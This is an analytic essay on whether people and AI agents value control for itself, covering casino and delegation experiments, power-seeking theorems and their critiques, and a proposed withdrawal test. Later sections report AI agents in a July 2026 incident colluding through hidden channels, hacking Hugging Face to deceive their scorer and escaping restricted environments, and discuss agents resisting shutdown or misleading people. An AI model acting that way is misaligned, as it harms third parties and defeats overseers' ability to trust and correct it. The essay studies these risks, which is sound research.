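If we assume that the tokens don't affect what the gambler can do later, the two theories imply different choices in the casino. Rooms H and Z both offer two machines, so the gambler's actions can be equally varied in each, and all the machines are equally unpredictable. A gambler who follows the maximum occupancy principle should therefore be indifferent between the rooms, whereas one who seeks empowerment should prefer H, as Mistry and Liljeholm's students did.

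The maximum occupancy principle predicts that people will want to choose for themselves even in room Z, because auto-play leaves them nothing to do. This fits Munuera and colleagues' finding that participants liked to choose even when it gained them nothing, but not Liljeholm and colleagues' finding that students showed no detectable preference for playing room Z themselves.

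## Do people value control for itself or for what it brings?

An agent built to like control, one that learned to like it and one that plans for changes in what it wants will usually make the same choices, because control is usually useful. Their choices differ when control isn't useful. The table shows what should happen to a preference for control in five cases, and also covers the possibility that people overrate what their choices can do.

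| Case | Intrinsic value | Cached value | Planning | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control visibly stops paying | Stays | Fades with experience | Vanishes at once | Fades as the error becomes clear |
| Wants are certain not to change | Stays | Fades with experience | Vanishes | Stays |
| The person knows exactly what each action does | Stays | Stays | Stays if wants may change | Vanishes |
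| The decision affects only other people | Stays, if control over anything counts | May carry over from the person's own affairs | Vanishes, unless they care about the others | Vanishes, unless they care about the others |
| Control keeps paying over long training | Unchanged | Grows until it matches what control earns | Unchanged | Shrinks as the odds become clear |

(In the second case, planning predicts no preference only if both situations offer what the person wants.)

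A cached value fades more slowly when people learn more slowly. Suppose control has long earned someone an extra 50 cents a round, so they value it at 50 cents, and then it stops earning anything. If their learning rate is 0.1, the stored value falls to 17 cents after 10 rounds and 2 cents after 30. If the rate is 0.01, the value is still 31 cents after 48 rounds, and an experimenter who stopped there could easily mistake the remaining value for an intrinsic one.

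### Planning for prices nobody has announced

In 2022 Liljeholm directly compared planning with a surrogate reward in a new version of the casino task. The 120 participants played online for real money. They could see every machine's odds, but token prices changed each round, could be negative, and appeared only after players had committed to a room. Each person chose a room 48 times and played it four times after each choice. The two machines in a room differed by 0, 0.06, 0.22 or 0.29 bits, all much less than the 0.7 bits of room H. Some rooms were on auto-play.

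Liljeholm fitted three models to the choices. Each starts with what a room has paid in the past and adds a free-choice bonus, γ, if people play the room themselves. One model stops there. Another treats divergence as a surrogate reward, with a weight λ for how much the person values it. The third plans ahead, by imagining each colour at every whole-dollar price from −$3 to $3, working out which machine would then pay more, and averaging the results. In rooms H and Z, the models would add these amounts to past earnings:

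| Model | Room H, playing oneself | Room Z, playing oneself | Either room, computer plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice bonus only | γ | γ | 0 |
| Bonus and surrogate reward | γ + 0.7λ | γ | 0 |
| Bonus and planning | γ + $0.80 | γ | 0 |

The 80 cents a play comes entirely from being able to switch, since either machine in room H on its own would average zero over all those prices.

The planning model predicted people's choices best. It also earned the most in a simulation with 1,000 gamblers, but it beat the surrogate model by only 0.14 standard deviations, and the simulation drew its prices from exactly the range the planning model assumes. The bonus-only model earned the least. Liljeholm concluded that people use divergence for planning and don't find it rewarding in itself.

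### How much did planning win by?

The surrogate model has one more adjustable number than the other two, and Liljeholm's measure of fit, the corrected Akaike score, penalises a model for each one:

Penalty = 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and n is the number of choices it has to predict. With 48 choices, the penalty is 6.5 points for three parameters and 8.9 for four. The surrogate model becomes the bonus-only model when λ is zero, so it can never fit worse than the bonus-only model. Its score can be at most 2.4 points worse, which is the difference between the two penalties.

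Liljeholm reports that planning beat the surrogate model by 2.07 standard deviations and the bonus-only model by 0.41. If λ improved nobody's fit, these leads would be about 3.0 and 0.6 points, and the penalty would account for four fifths of the lead over the surrogate model. The true share could be smaller, because λ probably helped some people. Even so, the large lead over the surrogate model doesn't necessarily mean that planning predicted choices much better.

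The lead over the bonus-only model, which ignores the planned dollars, is easier to interpret because both models have three adjustable numbers. The lead is modest but real, even though the planning model adds those dollars at face value, with no adjustable weight. So people do seem to plan for prices they don't yet know.

Planning isn't a complete explanation, though, because the winning model also contains the bonus parameter γ. Liljeholm didn't test a model with planning but no bonus. The result is therefore evidence about whether people like actions that differ in their effects, but it doesn't establish why they like to choose.

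People also avoided rooms with two identical machines even when the computer was going to play, which none of the models predicts. They may have disliked the slightly less predictable outcomes in those rooms, or just the sight of two identical machines. People picked the room with more divergence 58% of the time when they would play themselves and 54% of the time when the computer would play, so about half of their preference above chance had nothing to do with control.

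Liljeholm also found that extra divergence attracted people more when it let them avoid a colour completely. Liljeholm takes this as a sign of planning for losses, but the planning model gives complete avoidance no special value. Suppose one room lets a player cut the chance of red from 10% to zero, and another lets them cut it from 30% to 20%, with blue making up the difference in both. By the model's formula, being able to switch is worth 11 cents a play in either room, so a planner would need a special liking for certainty to prefer the first. Liljeholm's comparison also involved the rooms with identical machines, which people avoided anyway.

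Prices changed in every round, so planners always had a reason to want control. The experiment can show that people plan, but not whether they would stop wanting control if planning gave them no reason to want it.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, the economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured the value of control by first asking people on what terms they would hand a decision to someone else. Those terms should make keeping the decision and delegating it equally attractive. Each option amounts to a gamble, and participants later valued the two gambles with no decision attached. If someone values the gamble from delegating at 110 points and the gamble from deciding at 100, the right to decide must have been worth 10 points to them. Most participants put a positive value on the right to decide. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux point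 out that this leaves open what people like about deciding, since a wish for autonomy is only one possibility.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people choose whether to bet on themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of the odds, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

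*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), the working paper behind that article, reports a smaller difference. In its main analysis, people estimated the odds and then saw their own estimates when they chose between two $20 bets. They bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, while their estimates implied a rate of 56.3%. The 64.9% figure there is the rate among 22 other people, who chose without estimating anything. The smaller difference is the safer measure because it compares people's choices with their own beliefs.

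There was also a limit to how much people would give up for control. When the two chances of winning were within ten percentage points, people bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, 12 points more than their estimates implied. When the gap was more than 20 points, they nearly always took the better odds. The choices of 69 people were consistent with placing a fixed value on control. By the strictest count, 45 of them gave up nothing for it, 18 accepted worse odds to bet on themselves and 6 accepted worse odds to avoid doing so. The average willingness to accept worse odds for control therefore came from about a quarter of these people.

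Even so, the method may hide part of the premium. To get honest estimates, the experimenters made people in effect choose between betting on themselves and betting on a random draw. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* considers someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of doing well but would rather bet on herself than on a random draw with a 70% chance of winning. Her choices would suggest that she is overconfident, when in fact she likes control. Correcting for her stated confidence would then remove some of the preference that the analysis is meant to measure.

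*The intrinsic value of choice* reports the highest prices for keeping control. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot asked 50 people to choose between unfamiliar shapes to win £10 or avoid losing £10. There was no pattern to learn, so people were right half the time. They could also leave the choice to a computer advisor with a known success rate and fee. Half of the advisors were worth using, but people delegated on only 29% of all trials. They kept the decision on almost half of the trials where delegating was better, but delegated on only 5% of trials where it was worse.

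Participants thought they were right 57% of the time. After accounting for this belief, the researchers estimated that the average person would give up £2.50 to keep a decision about a gain and £3.53 to keep one about a loss. These estimates varied widely between people. Participants actually lost about 70 pence a trial through poor delegation.

The £2.50 is half of what a person could expect to win by choosing alone, and far more than the premium in the quiz study. Part of the difference may be that people in the shapes study disliked paying a computer, since the quiz bets involved a human partner and no fee. The researchers also argue that participants knew what control was costing them, because their estimates of how often they delegated well were correct on average. But people can know how often they decide wrongly without knowing which decisions were wrong, or that most of their mistakes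 were failures to delegate.

Participants saw no results during the delegation task, so a cached value, which fades only when experience contradicts it, had no chance to fade. The researchers call the value of choice intrinsic, but they suggest that it may have arisen because choosing and reward so often go together, which would make it a cached value.

### Buying power over worthless points

People may want to make their own decisions because they expect to look after their own interests best. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) removed that motive by selling control over somebody else's outcomes. Two players each start with $12.30, and one can spend up to $2 for the power to change the other's earnings. In a round where each dollar buys $2 of change in either direction, a buyer who spends $1 can set the other player's earnings anywhere from $10.30 to $14.30. A buyer who then chooses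 $13.30 has wasted 50 cents, because spending 50 cents would have bought enough power.

Participants often bought power they didn't use. Gidseg also offered them the same final payments without the power. They tended to prefer $12.30 for each player to the result they had earlier paid for, so the result can't have been their main reason for paying. In another version, the buyer could change only the partner's points, which were worth nothing, and many people spent the same amount as when money was at stake. Whether the partner would learn who had held the power made no difference.

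The most common type of buyer, 37% of participants, raised the partner's earnings in some rounds and lowered them in others. Another 28% only raised them, and 10% only lowered them. The remaining 24% bought power once or never.

People planning for their own future wants have no reason to buy power over a stranger's worthless points, so the buyers must have had some other motive. That motive needn't be a strong liking for power, because the experimenter paid out only one of the 50 rounds, and a dollar spent in any round therefore cost at most 2 cents on average. Buyers also had little else to do in the game and may have been curious or bored. Points usually matter in games, so people could also have valued control over them out of habit learned from other games.

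Unlike worthless points, real power over others often comes with responsibility. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* presents a model in which handing over a decision can feel like either a loss of control or a relief. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* notes that people commonly give up control for economic security, and that there is as much evidence of people not wanting to choose as of people wanting to. Someone who makes that trade can still value control, since they may value security more.

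### What changes with age

If people learn to value choice because it has brought them good results, they might value it more as they get older. Nussenbaum, Hartley and colleagues tested this in *Sensitivity to the Instrumental Value of Choice Increases Across Development*, with 92 people aged 10 to 25 and another 150 aged 8 to 25. Participants chose for themselves more often than the rewards justified, but they also did so more when choosing earned more. The general bias towards choosing was the same at every age, but sensitivity to what choosing could earn rose from childhood to early adulthood.

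This suggests two components, a constant bias and a response to usefulness that takes years to develop. The researchers treat the bias as the intrinsic value of choice, but it could also be a cached value that children have finished learning by age eight. Even at a learning rate of 0.01, a cached value is within 1% of its final level after 459 experiences, and a child makes that many choices long before age eight. A value learned at that rate should fade equally fast if choosing stops bringing rewards, but comparing ages can't test this.

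### Does the sense of control rest on reward?

*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes that reward contributes to perceived control at every stage. In this account, people seek out the chance to choose because it is attractive in itself. When their actions bring good results, they learn to prefer choosing even more. Frequent rewards also make them more alert and motivated, and help them go from experiencing control in one situation to believing they have control in general.

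Much of the evidence comes from brain imaging. The striatum responds more to a cue that a choice is coming than to a cue that no choice is coming. Even when people can only lose money, the striatum responds this way and they still prefer to choose. In another experiment, people performed better after a free choice that had nothing to do with the task.

The striatum responds to anything a person has learned to associate with reward, so a response there can't show whether the value of choosing is intrinsic. The response also isn't entirely reliable, since another imaging study found no average difference between the two kinds of cue.

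Ly and colleagues define perceived control as the belief that one can influence events "in order to gain rewards and avoid punishments". This definition includes reward, but it describes a belief in control, which can depend on reward even if the desire for control doesn't. For instance, people who often see a light come on overestimate their influence over it, whether or not they care about having influence.

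Some experiments also show that people and animals can detect control when they can't infer it from reward. Examples include Ligneul's task, in which the shapes earned no payment, and a comparison of rats that could control shocks with rats that received the same shocks but couldn't control them. Reward influences people's judgements of control, but they don't need it to notice that their actions matter.

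### When a learned taste outlives its use

A taste that began as a means to something else may continue after it stops being useful. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this "functional autonomy" in 1937. One of his examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker.

Whether the banker's longing is intrinsic depends on whether "intrinsic" describes where a value came from or what it depends on now. He learned the longing, so it isn't intrinsic in origin. But if it no longer depends on any reward, it will affect his behaviour just as an intrinsic value would. We can call such a learned value autonomous.

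But the example doesn't show that the longing is autonomous. A banker who never sails gets no new evidence about sailing, so an ordinary cached value would also remain. The test would be whether he still longed to sail after many voyages that brought him nothing. The people who chose between shapes were in a similar position, since they never saw whether their choices had been rewarded.

A proper test would remove the benefit of control and let people see the results. An experimenter could train one group in rooms where control earns extra money and another in rooms where it doesn't. Both groups would then learn that prices will never change again and that control earns nothing. They would play several hundred more rounds in which they could pay a small fee for control.

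| Why people want control | What they should do after the benefit ends |
|---|---|
| Planning | Both groups stop paying at once |
| Cached value that still needs reward | The group that earned extra pays more at first, then stops |
| Autonomous learned value | The group that earned extra keeps paying more |
| Intrinsic value | Both groups keep paying about the same amount |

Values that people bring from outside the laboratory would complicate even this test. Both groups would have found control useful all their lives, and would continue to benefit from it between sessions, so a cached value that everyday life keeps renewing could look intrinsic. Conversely, if people stopped paying for control, they might have learned only that it is useless in this particular game. The experimenter could check by offering them control in a new game, where they should start paying again if they still value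 control elsewhere.

No experiment described here has carried out the whole test. Munuera and colleagues came closest. They found that people preferred to choose even when rewards were certain, and that this preference held steady over about 48 trials. A planner would have had no reason to prefer choosing, and a cached value that fades quickly should have weakened. But a cached value learned at a rate of 0.01 would still have kept more than 60% of its strength after that many trials.

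## Would learned AI agents come to value control?

An AI agent that gathers passwords, money or computing capacity could have several reasons for doing so. Its designers may have rewarded it for having control, which would give control intrinsic value for the agent. Training may have left it with a cached value, because having control usually went with success. Or it may have no liking for control and simply work out that control would help with its present task. (To say that an AI agent wants something means here only that it reliably acts to get it, whether or not it feels anything.)

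Researchers reward some simulated agents for empowerment, but a company that needs an agent to fix software has little reason to do so. The other two routes are more likely, and the evidence on people makes both plausible. Liljeholm's gamblers planned for prices they didn't yet know, and Munuera and colleagues' participants preferred to choose even when choosing gained them nothing. By analogy, AI agents would seek control mostly when they planned and found it useful, and partly out of habit.

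The analogy is loose, however, because AI agents have no ancestors who passed on a liking for control. Training on many tasks could also produce this liking, but by Samuelson and Swinkels' reasoning it should do so only in agents that underestimate how useful control is. An agent that plans well doesn't need the liking to correct for this error, so better planning makes the second route less likely and the third more likely.

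People also don't know what they will want next week, whereas an AI agent usually gets its goal in a written prompt and keeps it until the task ends. It doesn't have to prepare for its goal to change during the task, although it may need control to get past obstacles. People also keep learning, but developers usually fix a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. A cached value for control may then never fade, even if control repeatedly proves useless.

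### A corridor with an off switch

The planning route has a mathematical argument behind it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best for most reward functions. They measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from a state s by its POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can earn from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't change it. It then averages this difference over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step.

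Suppose an agent in a corridor can switch itself off permanently or enter a room with a desk and a window. In the room it can stay at either place or move between them. Each state, including being off, has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent at the desk can choose the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. A third place to stay would raise that to 3/4.

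A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. If the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them:

| Off | Desk | Window | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay at the desk |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay at the window |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay at the desk |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay at the window |

Staying on is best in four of the six. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any reward function, if the agent could stay forever in some state other than shutdown, then at least as many of the ways to reassign its rewards to the states favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down. The proof is about optimal agents, which always act in the best way for their rewards, and it assumes that they maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about the next step would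 be equally likely to prefer the off switch or the room.

The more places an agent can stay, the stronger the result. In the original example, the agent can stay in three places besides the off state, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that avoiding shutdown is then best for at least three quarters of the rearrangements. Pac-Man has thousands of possible situations, so perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

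Another theorem applies to agents with any degree of patience. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with only the states renamed, the first action tends to bring more POWER. Under some further conditions, it also tends to be the best choice, but few environments have the symmetry the theorem requires.

More POWER isn't always better, though. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one path leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3. With random rewards, the path to lower POWER is still the better choice two thirds of the time, because the other is usually a detour.

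None of these agents values control for its own sake. POWER resembles the sum in Kreps's theorem, with reward functions in place of tastes, but Kreps's diner is unsure what they will want, whereas each of these agents knows its reward function. An agent rewarded for being at the desk stays on because it can't get there if it is switched off. Permanently losing access to the window would not matter to its reward. The average over goals is useful only to an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal.

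Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents rarely act optimally, that real agents seldom see the full state of their environment, and that designers try to choose good reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### Does counting goals predict what an agent will do?

The theorem matters to the debate about AI risk because of instrumental convergence, the broader idea that some means, such as staying in operation and having resources, help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

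Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people don't rob banks, because they also care about others and about the law. Likewise, an AI agent could find power useful and still not pursue it by every available means. This is a fair objection to using the theorem to predict catastrophe. Resisting shutdown is far less extreme than taking over, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent that does the first would also do the second.

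Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the counting itself. Suppose we replace the off state with Dreamland, a set of nine states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. The agent can move freely between them but can never leave. It now has eleven states it can stay in, nine of them in Dreamland, so if the rewards all differ, a patient agent should go to Dreamland in 9 of every 11 rearrangements of the rewards. If the count predicts behaviour, we can get a dangerous agent to enter Dreamland permanently by adding enough sheep-counting states. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state either.

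A defender of the theorem could reply that the nine states should count as one, because goals worth giving an agent mostly concern the outside world. That seems right, but it assumes something about which goals agents have. The worthless dial in the casino raises the same difficulty for empowerment.

Thorstad also objects that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about that agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean they nearly became one. If we added blackmail and murder to their options, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but the person would be no more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how upbringing, or training in an AI's case, produces values.

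The best reply is that training can produce the wrong goals. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that gives good results in training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This is a small example of a means becoming a goal, since keys are useful for opening chests.

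Thorstad doubts that systems trained on most of human knowledge would make such crude mistakes. When asked, the language model GPT-4o said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task to complete. In July 2026, AI agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company's computers was unethical and outside their task, but joined the attack anyway. Moral understanding therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will act morally, though that incident was very far from a takeover.

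### When does one option give more power than another?

Thorstad's criticism leaves open whether any version of the claim about power is true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to an earlier version of that criticism with a more general model. The agents in this model have random goals and maximise the average value of their outcomes. Each outcome is equally likely to be the one an agent wants, any pattern of values is possible, and every agent cares about something.

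If one situation offers every gamble that another does and some more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. It does so with probability 1 if the first situation extends the available gambles in every direction. That could happen when an agent gets more money or computing capacity, which makes it better at achieving anything. It would then even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that situation.

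Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what agents with random goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

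| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first option and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. Which option offers more useful power depends on what kinds of goals agents tend to have. Oberman calls this dependence on a distribution of goals the known weak point of the power-seeking theorems.

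Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value could do better than that, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. So the prediction is strongest for agents with a real chance of gaining enormous power. It is weaker where many agents hold each other in check and seeking power is risky. It may also fail if an agent can already expect to get most of what it wants.

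Tarsney doesn't claim that trained agents have random goals, and notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If friends sharing a pizza will all go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. One friend's power limits another's when they want different things and won't give way.

Whether an agent seeks influence can depend as much on its time horizon as on its goals. Oberman models an AI adviser that can affect the world only through a person who may follow its advice. The adviser earns reward for approval in each round. It can also put effort into making the person rely on it more, which increases its later influence. In Oberman's worked example, the best adviser never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen. Reward is defined the same way in both cases and includes nothing for influence, so the adviser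 builds reliance only because the longer session leaves enough time for the added influence to make the effort worthwhile.

### Would training turn a means into an end?

Alexander Turner has also made a quite different argument, according to which trained agents would seek power for its own sake. It doesn't depend on counting reward functions. It has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision.
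2. Doing so will strengthen whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and that behaviour will carry over to new tasks.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power of some kind, such as money, access or computing capacity.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reward it for gaining power again and again.
6. The parts of the system that training strengthens will probably favour gaining power for the AI itself, and not only for the user.

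The first five premises are fairly safe if power just means access to modest things such as computers and money. An agent that runs experiments has to reserve computers, and one that manages a business has to get money. The sixth premise is less safe, because rewarding an action when it is useful might only teach the agent to take it when it is useful.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each task it finishes, and 90% of tasks need extra access to a computer system. Each time the agent gets this access, it receives a penalty of 0.01 points. An agent that always gets access averages 0.990 points a task, and one that gets it only when necessary averages 0.991. Training barely favours the second agent, and the first agent's rule is simpler to learn. If the penalty is 0.2 points and only half of the tasks need access, the two agents average 0.80 and 0.90, so training clearly favours the more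 selective one.

It is plausible that agents rewarded for gaining power when it is useful would come to want it regardless, if power is easy to get and nearly always helps. This is much less plausible if training includes many tasks in which taking more power than necessary lowers their reward. Developers can influence this by penalizing agents for access they don't use.

The sixth premise also involves a shift from power for the user to power for the AI. An agent that reserves a computer to finish a user's job takes the same action whether it cares about the job or about having the computer. A reward based on results is the same for both motives, so it neither discourages the selfish one nor favours it. Something else would have to favour the selfish motive, such as its being easier to learn.

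Turner compares the argument with an explanation of why AI systems flatter people. Users approve of flattering answers, training rewards approval, and the systems come to flatter even where nobody wants it. The comparison shows that a habit can continue where it serves no purpose, but flattery is easier to acquire because it earns immediate approval in almost any conversation, while access to a computer helps only with tasks that need it.

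A desire for power that arose this way would be a cached value, and it would be an autonomous one only if it persisted after the rewards stopped. Turner predicts that such agents would gather extra resources "just in case" in unfamiliar situations, without any larger plan. A pure planner would do so only if it expected to need them.

### What were the agents of July 2026 after?

In July 2026, the agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research,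 an AI safety group.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by permitted methods, so they looked for a way to deceive the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The agents also tended to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They gained extensive control over other people's computers, but in the investigators' account they wanted that control as a means to other goals.

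The way the attack wound down fits that account. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply once the agents had found nothing there that would help them fool the scorer. Agents that wanted access for its own sake should have continued. But this evidence is weak, because many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs by then.

Persistence is a simpler explanation for some of the behaviour, and OpenAI partly blames it in its own report, which Reece (2026) quotes. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they put more reasoning into it. An agent that has learned never to give up will collect more and more access when it is stuck, even if access has no value for it.

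Some of these habits may have begun in training. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. One researcher also told them that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why the agents took on assignments from one another. This suggests that behaviour can spread from training to situations where nobody wants it, as Turner's second premise requires. But these habits are cooperation and cheating, not a general liking for control, and the investigation did not cover how they arose.

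The investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may leave out what actually drove a decision. There was so much of this text that Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents to analyse it, and those agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that the resulting summaries may have been too charitable.

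The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents also broke out of restricted environments to cheat on tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The report counts any reason an agent might have for attempting something harmful as a motive, so its conclusion doesn't imply that agents like having control.

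In both companies' incidents, the agents had a task that access might help with. A planner, an agent with a cached value for access, and an agent that merely kept trying could all have behaved in much the same way.

### A withdrawal test for machines

Telling these motives apart would require a version of the withdrawal test proposed for people. Researchers could train some copies of a model on tasks where extra access brings higher scores and others on tasks where it doesn't, then give both groups tasks where access carries a small penalty and is plainly useless. The test would be easier to run than with people, because an AI agent has no outside life in which control remains useful, and researchers can switch its learning off and on.

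| Why the trained agent seeks access | Learning switched off | Training continues, with a fee for access |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Stops once it knows that access is useless | Doesn't seek access |
| Cached value | Continues | Fades |
| Autonomous learned value | Continues | Fades much more slowly than other learned habits, or not at all |
| Designers still reward control | Continues | Continues if the reward exceeds the fee |

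The first column separates planning from the rest, and the second helps separate the others from one another. Comparing the two groups of copies would show whether the original training was responsible. The tasks should be easy enough that the agent never gets stuck, to rule out mere persistence.

The agents would also have to believe that access was useless. The agents in the July incident wrongly thought that the scorer would read the record of their actions, and they spent a lot of effort on ways to alter it. An observer who knew how the scoring worked might have concluded that they liked altering records. Researchers could check an agent's beliefs by asking it to predict its score with and without access, though a dishonest agent could give false predictions.

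Oberman's adviser can be used for another test. If the operator often enough erases the history that the adviser and user share, it is no longer worthwhile for the adviser to make the user rely on it. If an adviser knows this and still tries to make people depend on it, planning for later rounds doesn't explain its behavior.

### Rewarding AI for people's control

Designers could also try rewarding an AI for how much control people have. Heitzig and Potham proposed this in 2025, using their measure of a person's power. The AI needs a model of what people would do if they had each possible goal, but it doesn't have to guess which goal a person actually has.

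In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham add up power across people in a way that protects those who have least. In a simple case, the formula is

Total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power of each person)

The total is 0 if two people have 1 bit each, and −0.32 if one has 2 bits and the other has none. If the person with 2 bits had 10 instead, the total would still be slightly below 0, so the AI could never justify taking away one person's last bit by empowering the other.

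This objective leads to some sensible behaviour that ordinary empowerment doesn't. An AI that maximised a person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but people make mistakes when they have too many. Suppose someone is seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend, the AI should offer that person about six options.

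The AI would also check before doing something irreversible. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delays matter only a little, their score for getting what they want is 0.89 when the AI obeys at once. Asking for confirmation once raises the score to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the extra delay and the chance of a mistaken reply.

However, rewarding an AI for the control people have doesn't stop it from seeking control for itself. Heitzig and Potham find that their AI would usually prevent people from destroying it, because an AI that is switched off can't help anyone. It would normally let people pause it, unless they would lose too much without its help. It would have more reason to resist as it became more useful.

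Heitzig and Potham list other problems. The AI might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also mislead people about one another. If everyone would be better off cooperating but each person expects the others to cheat, the AI could raise their measured power by giving them false confidence in each other. Heitzig and Potham are not sure this is a fault, since it happens only when it increases people's power overall, but people who care about knowing the truth may think it is.

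A deeper disagreement is whether people have power if they depend on an AI's cooperation. Suppose a person can achieve any of four goals with an assistant's help, but only one without it. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives them 2 bits of power as long as the assistant can be expected to help. Oberman counts only what a person could guarantee whatever an AI adviser said. This draws on the philosophical idea that people at someone else's mercy are unfree, even if that person is kind. An assistant that made itself indispensable could increase a person's power by the first measure while reducing it by the second.

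Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy in which the AI plans as if it might at any moment start acting at random, or even against people's power. The AI would then have a reason to teach people to manage without it. The strength of that reason would depend on the probability of failure its designers told it to assume.
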